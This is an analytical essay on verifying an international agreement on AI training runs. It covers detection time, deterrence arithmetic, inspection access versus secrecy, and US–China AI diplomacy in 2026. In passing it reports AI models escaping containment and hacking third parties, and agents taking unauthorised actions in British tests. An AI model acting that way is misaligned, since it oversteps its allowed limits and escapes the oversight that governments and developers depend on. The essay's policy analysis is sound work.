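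The United States detected the radar and then argued about what to do. According to the Foreign Service Journal, the question is therefore both whether a country could detect a violation and whether it has remedies that could reverse the damage in time. Fetter warns that nobody can settle in advance what will count as "significant" or "timely".

### How nuclear inspectors set a goal

The IAEA has to choose figures anyway to decide how often to inspect, and it chooses cautiously. Its significant quantities allow for material lost during manufacturing. Its conversion times, for turning material into weapon components, assume that the state has already built and tested its workshops and finished every non-nuclear part of the bomb.

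The time available for detection should roughly match the conversion time, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. Inspectors may take longer in a country where the IAEA has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

| Material | Amount that matters | Conversion time, and roughly the time to detect |
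|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of either, such as oxides | The same | 1–3 weeks |
| Either material in used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The inspection goal for a facility covers both quantity and time. Inspectors must be able to conclude that nobody has removed a significant quantity over an accounting period, even a little at a time. They must also check often enough to rule out a sudden removal. The probability of detection need not be close to 100 per cent. In one IAEA example, inspectors count fresh fuel items and measure enough of them to have a 50 per cent chance of finding a gross defect.

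By these estimates, inspectors visited Iraq too rarely before 1991. They came every six months, but a fully prepared state could have converted the highly enriched uranium there within three months. Other states had time to respond because Iraq was not fully prepared, rather than because of the inspection schedule.

### The equivalent for AI

An AI inspectorate could treat ten thousand chips as its significant quantity, since that many can reach the illustrative threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations in about ninety days. It would look for missing chips before a training run began, much as the IAEA looks for missing plutonium before anyone builds a bomb. It would have to lower the figure regularly as algorithms improved.

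Conversion time is harder to apply to AI, because a finished model needs almost none. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each would be a two-terabyte file, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can copy in about four and a half hours. Other states could then seize every chip in the country and still not know whether they had every copy. The deadline for inspectors should therefore be the end of training at the latest, and perhaps earlier, because a partly trained model may already be useful.

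Governments also need time to confirm an alarm, confront the violator and act. If this takes thirty days, inspectors have to detect the run at least thirty days before it finishes.

| Hidden chips | Length of a run at the threshold | Latest useful day for detection |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 180 days | Day 150 |
| 10,000 | 90 days | Day 60 |
| 20,000 | 45 days | Day 15 |
| 30,000 | 30 days | Before the run begins |

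A cheat with more chips is easier to find but leaves less time to respond. At thirty thousand chips, inspectors would have to discover the missing hardware or the preparations before training starts, because even detecting the training on its first day would be too late.

Harack and colleagues point out that there may be gaps between when the rules apply, when the inspected state commits itself to a record, when inspectors check that record, and when governments respond. The inspected state may prefer long gaps, because it can worry less about its secrets if inspectors see the data only after a delay. A delay of several months might be acceptable if inspectors only wanted to establish whether a state had kept its word, but it would be useless for warning about a ninety-day training run. Daley wants checks during training, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and graduated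 penalties such as extra inspections or the loss of market access.

Finishing a model may not bring an immediate advantage. A government still has to run it, and might need months to turn it into better weapons or a stronger economy. Other states could use those months to catch up or defend themselves. But negotiators who relied on this delay would be guessing about the abilities of a model that did not yet exist.

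### When cheating does not pay

Inspectors can prevent violations that they would sometimes miss, if the risk of exposure puts governments off trying. Suppose that successful cheating is worth G to a government and that exposure costs it L, both compared with complying. Let *d* be the chance that inspectors catch the violation in time to deny the gain. The average return from cheating is:

(1 − *d*) × G − *d* × L

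Cheating does not pay when this is less than zero, which means:

*d* > G ÷ (G + L)

| Value of success compared with the cost of exposure | Detection chance above which cheating does not pay |
|---|---|
| One-ninth | 10% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 9 times | 90% |
| 99 times | 99% |
| 999 times | 99.9% |

The three independent checks in the earlier example together catch 87.5 per cent of violations. That is enough to deter a government as long as it would gain less than seven times as much from success as it would lose from exposure. With the 20 per cent chance of a common failure, the checks catch only 70 per cent, and the limit falls to about 2.3 times.

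The formula assumes that leaders weigh average gains against average losses and judge *d* correctly. Leaders who overestimate their ability to hide a programme may cheat even when the true chance of detection is high enough. Krass concluded in SIPRI's *Verification* (1985) that verification deterred militarily significant secret violations, but he did not think it deterred governments from stretching a limit slightly to see how the other side would react.

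Late detection weakens deterrence a great deal when the prize is large. If inspectors eventually find every violation, but find one in five only after the cheat has secured its gain, the cheat suffers a loss L every time and keeps a gain G a fifth of the time. Cheating is then worthwhile on average whenever G is more than five times L. If G is nine times L, inspectors must be late in fewer than one case in nine to deter cheating.

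### If the prize is a decisive advantage

Many people expect far more than a temporary lead. An essay in Lawfare, which criticises the race between the United States and China, describes the possible prize as unassailable military dominance. A country that came second could face annihilation if war followed. Fear of coming second also adds to G, because a government that expects its rival to cheat may cheat too, even if it has no wish to dominate anyone.

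With a prize this large, the required chance of detection approaches certainty. If the gain from success is 999 times the loss from exposure, inspectors must catch more than 99.9 per cent of violations in time. No existing proposal for AI verification offers evidence of a detection rate close to that. Late detection would hardly deter a state, because nobody could punish it once it was unassailable.

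Other states could respond by raising L. If G is 99 times L and they make exposure ten times as damaging, the required chance falls from 99 to 91 per cent. MIRI, a research institute that advocates a halt to the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), proposes penalties ranging from sanctions to the destruction of AI infrastructure. But leaders might doubt that anyone would carry out the harshest threats against a country with nuclear weapons. Severe penalties also make a false accusation more dangerous.

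States could also reduce G. Under the reference agreement, every party may keep training large models openly, so a secret run would often give a cheating state only a modest lead. That would not deter a government that expected a lasting monopoly, and better inspection probably could not either.

### If the cheat fears its own system

A government might also lose control of the system it had built in secret. The Center for American Progress wrote in September 2026 of companies' internal models that had escaped containment and hacked third parties, and warned that AI might outstrip people's ability to control it. Suppose a successful cheat has a chance *r* of losing control, at a cost to itself of H. The prize is then worth:

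(1 − *r*) × G − *r* × H

If G and H are both nine times L, the required chance of detection is 90 per cent when there is no risk of losing control, 84 per cent when the risk is 20 per cent, and 64 per cent when it is 40 per cent. At 50 per cent, the government's expected gain is zero, so no inspections are needed to deter it. If losing control would be ten times as bad as winning would be good, a risk of about 9 per cent is enough to remove the incentive.

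Risk deters a government from cheating only if the government believes in it. A government might think its own engineers are careful and its rival's are reckless, and the government least worried about losing control of its AI would be the hardest to deter. A covert project might also be more dangerous than an open one, because fewer outsiders could spot mistakes.

This fear makes the rival less likely to cheat, but the danger behind it also makes each missed violation more harmful, since a system that escapes control could harm every country. A verifying government might therefore be satisfied that inspections deter a rational rival and still want a higher chance of detection to protect itself against a reckless one.

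### Three inspections or seven

Engineers can estimate *d*, but they cannot tell a government how much it values dominance or how much risk it should accept. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to argue that deciding how much verification is enough is a political judgement. He reports her view that the reasonable answers are limited by technical evidence, such as the smallest event instruments can detect, the cost of evasion and the rate of false alarms. Politicians, in her view, then decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate.

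Daley's example is the early 1963 negotiation over a complete ban on nuclear tests. Because an earthquake could be mistaken for a test, the two sides discussed inspecting suspicious sites. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley writes that neither figure came from a technical expert. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

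A calculation with invented figures shows why seismology could not have settled the dispute. Suppose instruments record twenty ambiguous events in a year, inspectors choose among them at random, and visiting the site of a secret test always reveals it. If one event is a secret test, three visits have a 15 per cent chance of finding it and seven have a 35 per cent chance. If a country needs five tests to gain anything useful, and five of the events are therefore tests, three visits have a 60 per cent chance of finding at least one and seven have a 92 per cent chance.

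Three visits would then be enough to deter a country that valued successful cheating about as much as it feared exposure, because the required chance of detection is 50 per cent. Seven would be needed if the country valued success nine times as much as it feared exposure. Even seven would be too few if a single test mattered greatly. Two officials who accept the same measurements could therefore choose different numbers of visits.

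People can also exploit technical doubts. Daley describes the argument over cavity decoupling, in which a country muffles a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground chamber. The method was real, but nobody knew how easily a country could build a suitable chamber and hide the other signs. Opponents of a test ban could assume that everything would go well for the cheat, while supporters could stress the difficulty of the work and the consequences of being caught.

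Some demands for inspection may be meant to fail. SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, a chapter of Krass's book, recounts an episode from President Nixon's arms talks with the Soviet Union. The chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, wrote that Nixon had told his team to demand on-site inspection if Moscow proposed banning missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Smith thought Nixon must have known that the Soviets were unlikely to accept. The book's preface observes that disagreements about verification often hide disagreements about whether arms control is desirable.

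Better instruments have not ended the argument about banning nuclear tests. Corden reported in 2013 that 280 of the 321 sites planned for the international monitoring system had sensors. The Heritage Foundation's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* argues that the ban is not "effectively verifiable" and that the United States cannot maintain a reliable arsenal without testing. Someone who accepts the second argument would have reason to oppose the treaty even if every test were certain to be detected.

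Technical evidence still matters, because no political decision can make a search protective if it misses nearly every serious violation. Gallagher's argument applies where the evidence leaves a range of defensible answers. That range is wide for AI because researchers have measured few of the relevant detection rates.

### How much could an agreement miss?

Some critics say that an honest state should not restrain itself if an inspected state might be running even one secret programme. Harack and colleagues test this view by imagining that perfect verification covers 80 per cent of a country's computing hardware and nothing covers the rest. They say that whether the unverified 20 per cent is acceptable depends on why the states wanted the agreement.

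The critics' position depends on the factual claim that a programme small enough to escape detection could win a lasting advantage, or do irreversible harm, before others could respond. If that is true, even a small chance of missing one may be too high. But states would not necessarily be safer without an agreement, because without inspections they would miss more programmes. Critics also have to show that the agreement would make an honest state more vulnerable, for example by slowing its own work while a cheat continued. This is a serious worry under a halt, but a weaker objection to the reference agreement, which lets honest states keep training.

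Advocates of a halt reply that inspectors need to prevent only serious efforts. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* compares an unapproved training run to a plane trying to take off without air-traffic controllers noticing. The comparison suits a declared data centre with inspectors on site, but a hidden centre is more like a private airstrip that controllers do not know about.

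MIRI expects some chips and some forbidden research to escape its proposed controls, but is optimistic that they will not be enough to run or scale up a serious AI effort. The author guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would remain hidden, though he says nobody knows. He expects the number to fall as chips wear out and inspectors find more of them.

This reply depends on how much computing power a serious effort needs and how quickly that amount falls. Much of MIRI's range is already uncomfortably high. About 32,000 such chips could complete a 10^26-operation run in ninety days. Under a halt, a cheat could take much longer, because nobody else would be moving ahead.

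Better algorithms would make the same hidden chips more dangerous each year, so MIRI also wants to restrict research. Limits on chips would not be enough to stop this progress. MIRI cites early evidence suggesting that researchers developed about two-thirds of recent algorithmic innovations with less computing power than 16 H100 chips provide. It acknowledges that it has no settled definition of forbidden research or plan for verifying the restrictions.

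One guess from MIRI is that if the 500 most important researchers stopped working on frontier AI, algorithms might improve at about a third of the present rate. If efficiency now triples every year, and a third of the rate means a third of the growth on a logarithmic scale, efficiency would instead grow by a factor of about 1.44 a year. After five years, 10,000 hidden chips would do the work of about 62,000 today, compared with 2.4 million if algorithms kept improving at the present rate. Keeping a leak tolerable may therefore depend more on controlling research than on finding the last few thousand chips.

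Governments could try to measure the danger by running a closely supervised "shadow" project with as many chips as they thought a cheat might have. This would show them what a hidden programme of that size could achieve, and so whether their standard for detection was strict enough. MIRI's paper expresses mixed feelings about the idea. Such a project would resemble the tests that security teams run on their own defences, but the participants would be doing the dangerous research that the halt was meant to stop.

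## Whether rival states would accept inspections and believe the findings

Two governments could agree on how likely inspectors must be to catch a violation and still fail to reach a deal, because each would have to let in the other's inspectors. Officials who distrust the rival, and perhaps the inspectors too, would then have to believe the findings.

### The price of letting inspectors in

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) argue that arms control is rare because transparency conflicts with security. As Daley summarises their argument, a state must see enough of its rival to judge compliance, but the same access can reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis or war. For example, an inspector who confirms that a base holds only ten missiles also learns where to strike them. The conflict is sharpest when a state cannot see enough from outside, and when forbidden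 and permitted work share a building.

An agreement is possible only if there is a level of access that satisfies both sides:

least access that gives enough assurance ≤ most access the inspected state will accept

A reciprocal agreement requires each state to accept inspections and believe the findings about the other. If either does not, there is no deal, even if both governments would prefer restraint. According to Koblentz, Saddam Hussein was an extreme case because he feared for his own safety.

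Vaynman and Volpe (2023) looked at why some technologies are harder to inspect without exposing secrets, and Daley draws two properties from their work. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Integration is how deeply the technology is embedded in legitimate industry. When military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look closely, and if the technology is also highly integrated, they see many secrets unrelated to compliance.

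Missiles in fixed silos are easy to verify because silos are large, stay in place and resemble little else, so satellites can find them. Biotechnology is harder to verify. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and inspecting the factory around it may reveal valuable processes unrelated to weapons. Daley thinks this only partly explains why the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, since negotiators also quarrelled over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls. But he thinks the technology made those quarrels harder to settle.

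Daley places large AI clusters somewhere between silos and fermenters. Other parts of the AI industry fall elsewhere on the two scales:

| Technology | Telling forbidden from permitted use | Mixture with other work |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos | Fairly easy, even from outside | Little |
| Advanced chip factories | Inspectors can count the output but cannot tell how buyers will use it | Mostly commercial, with valuable trade secrets |
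| Large AI data centres | The building is visible but its work is not | Commercial, scientific and military work may share machines |
| Small AI data centres | Hard even to find | Often indistinguishable from ordinary business computing |
| Biotechnology plants | Hard even from inside | Extensive |

Rival governments would probably find it easier to accept chip counts than detailed records of what each data centre ran. A government could move its secret work out of the large commercial centres and into a few military ones. Inspectors could then examine the commercial centres more freely, but the military centres would become the obvious place to hide a forbidden run.

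### Better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley accepts that remote sensors and automated analysis might let inspectors learn more while intruding less, but points out that the same tools can extract more secrets from the data. A series of harmless-looking compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures could reveal how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine these details with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers to estimate when the next model will be ready. It could also store the data and analyse them again years later with better AI.

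Daley describes a feedback loop. The inspected state fears spying and restricts access, so its rival remains unsure whether it is complying. Politicians and officials who must consent to the agreement then use this uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof. That requires more access, which increases the fear of spying.

Better analysis can make a previously possible deal impossible, as in this invented example. Each government values the agreement at 10 units and insists on at least a 70 per cent chance of detecting a violation. The table gives the value of the secrets each would lose, in the same units. Each level of access includes the levels listed above it.

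| Access | Detection today | Secrets lost today | Detection with better analysis | Secrets lost with better analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | 40% | 1 | 45% | 2 |
| Power and network data | 60% | 4 | 68% | 8 |
| Re-running sampled work | 80% | 8 | 86% | 16 |
| Job records and interviews | 90% | 14 | 94% | 28 |

Today the governments can agree on the third level, which meets the standard at a cost of 8. Better analysis raises the cost of that level to 16, more than the agreement is worth. The second level is then the most that either government would accept, and it detects only 68 per cent of violations, which is below the standard. The agreement is therefore no longer possible, even though detection has improved at every level. If opponents of the deal used the remaining doubt to raise the standard to 90 per cent, the governments would need the fourth level, at a cost of 28.

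The loop isn't inevitable, because if better analysis had raised detection at the second level to 72 per cent, the governments could have agreed on less access than before. Nobody has measured whether better analysis of AI computing would improve detection faster than it exposes secrets.

### Filterability

Daley wants designers to slow the loop by building in what he calls filterability. The monitoring system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, rather than rely only on inspectors' promises to ignore the secrets they come across. The inspected state should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. A technical body would state what each device can reveal beyond compliance, test how much leaks when inspectors repeat their questions or combine the answers with other data, and limit how long anyone keeps the data.

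How much an inspection reveals depends heavily on how its result is reported. A single "pass" or "fail" conveys at most one bit of information. A sensor that reported every hour how busy a data centre was, to the nearest per cent, could send about 14,000 bits in ninety days, and would probably show when each large job started and stopped. But the number of bits does not measure the harm, because a government might mind very much if its rival learned from a single bit whether a certain building was used by its intelligence service.

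Confidential computing can let inspectors get answers to some questions without seeing the underlying data. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, this is already possible on a limited scale for work that is not very sensitive. Highly sensitive work would need serious investment in secure data centres and verification equipment. A rival would most want to check the largest training runs, which are among the most sensitive work.

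Daley calls it a conjecture that filterability would work for frontier computing against a hostile state. He cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, which fall far short of an entire inspection system. A filter also covers only the channels that the agreement creates, so it cannot stop a government from combining a "pass" with what its spies and satellites have found.

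Filtering can also make disputes harder to settle. If inspectors keep only a "pass" result and new evidence later casts doubt on it, they have nothing to re-examine. The inspected state could keep the full data under seal and give inspectors a cryptographic hash, which they could use to detect any changes when the data were opened under an agreed procedure. This would help only if the state still handed over the data after a dispute began.

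### What would make a finding believable

Neither government would trust a monitor that the other had built and installed alone. The verifying state could instead build forty identical devices, and the inspected state could pick twenty at random to take apart and install the rest. If four of the forty contained a hidden transmitter, there would be a 95 per cent chance that the twenty taken apart included at least one of them. If only one contained it, the chance would be 50 per cent. The inspected state might still fail to recognise a transmitter, or overlook a design flaw shared by all forty. After installation, the inspected state could tamper with a device or swap it, so both sides would need seals on the devices and joint maintenance.

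To avoid part of this problem, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a design that controls how information moves through the system, so that the two sides do not have to trust the same chips.

Military sites need managed access, which limits what inspectors can see. A host might cover the racks and hide the code but let inspectors count chips and check that no fast cable connects the building to others. A dishonest host could still run a forbidden job on the covered racks, and a dishonest inspecting state could choose which sites to visit for their value as bombing targets. Exempting military sites would prevent inspectors from scouting them but would let any state that wanted to cheat do so there.

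The choice of inspectors matters as much as their equipment. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that the EU, the United States and China already have laws or initiatives under which oversight bodies audit AI safety. But these audits would not reassure a rival that distrusts the government behind them.

A team with inspectors from both rival states could help if they all saw the same evidence and signed the same record of it, even when they disagreed about what it meant. Their governments would then argue about the interpretation rather than the facts. Either government could still place intelligence officers on the team. If reports required unanimous agreement, either could also order its inspectors to block every unwelcome finding, so it would be better to let each side publish a dissent.

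Joint tests before a treaty would show how far states can trust the equipment. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that negotiators later built into the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban. AI is developing too fast for that timetable, so he suggests short rounds of testing, which could begin as separate national exercises or unofficial ones. The tests could include mock attempts to evade detection. A panel that both sides trust could handle the sensitive tests, keeping the methods secret but publishing the conclusions and their uncertainty.

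A state that planned to cheat would learn from these tests which tricks fail, and could keep its best trick secret. Opponents of an agreement could also keep demanding another round of tests. Daley wants new demands for access to be based on tested evidence, which would make this tactic harder.

The parties also need to agree in advance on rules for ambiguous evidence and refused visits. A refusal is weak evidence of cheating if honest states often refuse too. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival is cheating, and that a cheating state would refuse 80 per cent of requests. If an honest state would refuse 40 per cent to protect its secrets, a refusal raises the estimated chance of cheating only to 18 per cent. If managed access protected those secrets well enough that an honest state would refuse only 5 per cent, a refusal would raise it to 64 per cent. Protecting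 secrets well therefore helps the verifying state too, because honest states have less reason to refuse.

The rules could give a state ten days to admit inspectors or offer other evidence, with agreed penalties if it did neither. Without a deadline, a state that was cheating could negotiate over access until its training run had finished. An accuser could also abuse the procedure by requesting visits to one sensitive site after another. A yearly quota would limit this, but rival states would have to agree on the number, which the United States and the Soviet Union failed to do in their 1963 test-ban talks.

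### The argument that China would cheat

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that no such arrangement could work, calling meaningful verification "almost impossible against an adversary regime". According to an authors' note, the AI model Claude largely wrote the middle of the article, where that phrase appears, from ideas developed in conversation with one of them. Both edited the section and put their names to it, so it is fair to treat the argument as theirs.

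Dodge and Hochberg argue that AI leaves inspectors nothing to inspect, because the same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email without any change that inspectors could see. This is a strong objection to a treaty that tries to control how people use a finished model, but a weaker one to the reference agreement, which covers large training runs. They say that computing time, model weights and engineers' knowledge are not suited to inspections or ceilings either. But inspectors can count chips, and small experiments have shown some success in checking what declared chips do. Harack and colleagues think that many kinds of AI agreement could be verifiable even under pessimistic assumptions. Model weights and engineers' knowledge remain very hard to track.

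Some argue that companies' secrecy about their models makes effective verification impossible. Re-running sampled work in a jointly trusted data centre is meant to solve that problem, but nobody has shown that such a centre can protect the secrets it holds from a hostile state.

Dodge and Hochberg mainly argue that Beijing wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat. They offer no direct evidence of such a plan, but infer it from China's conduct under trade agreements, its political aims, and comparisons with Weimar and Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. However, people who design verification already assume that states may cheat. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make verification a key part of their draft treaty because the parties don't trust each other. The Soviet biological weapons programme is good evidence against a treaty without inspections, but it doesn't show that inspections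 would have failed.

Dodge and Hochberg say that American courts would enforce a treaty at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody obeyed it in China. If they are right, the same inspections would give less assurance about China than about the United States. Suppose inspectors have a 60 per cent chance of detecting a violation in either country. If journalists, courts and employees independently have a 50 per cent chance of exposing one in the United States but only a 5 per cent chance in China, the combined chance of detection is 80 per cent in the United States and 62 per cent in China. Inspectors in China would need a detection rate of about 79 per cent to close the gap. Either China would have to accept more intrusive inspections than the United States, or the United States would have to accept less certainty than China gets.

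Dodge and Hochberg also cite leaks in American export controls. In 2025 Singapore charged three men over servers that may have contained restricted chips. Reuters had earlier found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. An agreement would oblige Beijing to help stop such leaks, but Beijing might not comply.

The same leaks weaken Dodge and Hochberg's own proposal that the United States deny its rivals chips, cloud access, software and skilled people. They concede that nobody now polices these routes rigorously enough. They could reply that a leaky embargo still slows China down, whereas a verification system that misses a few thousand chips may miss a dangerous training run. That is a reasonable defence of export controls, but it does not show that the United States would be safer with export controls alone than with export controls and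 verification together.

Arms control can fail even when violations are known. Other governments knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did not stop it, and better inspectors would not have changed that. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if inspectors detected a secret training run in time but governments were unwilling to act.

They also say that China is behind in frontier models and chips, and would gain if an agreement slowed everyone else. This is a serious objection to a cap on AI development that China could evade. The reference agreement slows neither side, though a confident leader might still decline to join.

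Agreements can offer other benefits to attract members. Wasil and colleagues note that the IAEA and the OPCW help their members with peaceful nuclear energy and chemistry, and suggest that an AI body could share safe applications. Dodge and Hochberg see the nuclear case as a warning, because some of the technology and trained staff that spread under the American "Atoms for Peace" programme ended up in weapons programmes. An AI body could reduce this risk by running its services in the supplier's data centres instead of handing over the models. Recipients would then depend on the supplier, which many might dislike.

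### What worries Beijing

Chinese commentators are also suspicious of AI safety talks. According to a column in Jewish World Review, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, warned that such talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators claimed Washington had sought talks because it feared Beijing was gaining an advantage. President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI must always be under human control, but opposed "overstretching the national security concept".

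The magazine article *MAD problem* reports that some Chinese fear a request to share safety data is a trick to obtain technological secrets. It cites Tong Zhao, an arms-control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, who says Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior side. His account suggests that being behind makes them more wary of an agreement, perhaps because the stronger side could learn more from the same data. Dodge and Hochberg, by contrast, think China wants an agreement because it is behind.

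Chip accounting would increase this fear. A full list of China's chips would show American officials which export controls were working and which suppliers to investigate next. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). An agreement could forbid governments to use inspection data to enforce export controls. But Beijing would struggle to tell whether Washington had complied, because American officials could claim they had learned the same facts elsewhere.

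Scholars at Tsinghua University's Centre for International Security and Strategy (CISS) are cautious but interested. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun says that nuclear weapons and other key strategic capabilities are so sensitive that mutual transparency will be difficult in the near term. Sun also cites verification problems and a persistent lack of strategic trust, but thinks China and the United States still have strong reasons to cooperate as far as they can. A commentary published by CISS describes encouraging signs that the two countries are starting to agree on the importance of AI safety.

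Chinese scholars also have reason to want assurance about American systems. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) begins with British tests in which agents using Anthropic and OpenAI models took 19 unauthorised actions. The tests caused no known harm. A Chinese government worried about such failures would want evidence from American laboratories, just as the American government would want it from Chinese ones.

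Past talks have given each side grounds for complaint. *MAD problem* reports, citing people familiar with a 2024 meeting in Geneva, that China sent political officials who would not discuss AI safety until Washington lifted its export controls on advanced chips. American diplomats see this as part of a habit of using dialogue for political gain. Beijing may have found it odd to discuss shared dangers with a government that was restricting its access to chips.

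### Talks without inspections

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but have not agreed to inspect each other's AI computing. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes exchanges between their negotiating teams before the September 2026 Washington summit as candid and constructive. At the summit, according to the American account, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to create a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that Beijing called dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for advancing AI.

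War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) discusses confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that rivals take to reduce secrecy and avoid misunderstandings. It points out that these measures have no mechanisms for verification or enforcement. A channel for reporting incidents could help if an AI agent attacked a foreign network without orders, but it would not help Washington find a hidden training run, because Beijing would decide what to report.

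In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen to advance the new dialogue.

Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). According to the Chinese account, cooperation on AI would increase, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. On the same visit, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump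 Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). It is unclear whether the dialogue also held a session that month.

American and Chinese officials have talked informally about visiting each other's nuclear facilities, possibly including American national laboratories and their Chinese counterparts, according to Mint's *US, China discuss visits to nuclear sites as fears grow* (2026). The Chinese side first raised the idea. Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns*, report that the Trump administration is pushing for the visits, but there is no agreement yet. Guests on a guided tour would have no right to choose a building or return unannounced, though the visits might still help officials learn how to receive a rival at a secret site.

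Experts outside government have gone further on some subjects. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) says mutual interest has sustained it, rather than mutual trust. In September two participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, published proposals for the US and Chinese governments. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* lists protection for nuclear command systems, human control over serious cyberattacks and a military hotline among them. Neither government has endorsed the proposals. The reported measures are promises about conduct and ways to communicate in a crisis, and do not include the inspections that "nuclear-style" might suggest.

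*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) considers how to turn goals for AI governance into concrete claims that someone can check, and how to carry out verification research that both countries would trust. The Safe AI Forum published the paper, by Chinese and Western researchers, on 24 November. It discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The researchers say that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing, and that practical arrangements will also require work with public authorities and industry. Their collaboration shows that specialists from rival countries can work together on the problem, but it does not commit either government.

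American analysts disagree about whether the official dialogue should take up this work. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want to keep it a modest exchange of technical practices, with nothing like an arms-control negotiation and no discussion of export controls. Fist and colleagues, writing for the think tank IFP, recommend that Washington use the dialogue to prepare verification measures. The US and China could begin with a step that fits both views, such as testing the same power monitor on their own chips and comparing the error rates. Neither would have to admit an inspector or reveal a model, and both would learn whether the monitor was reliable enough to use in a later agreement.
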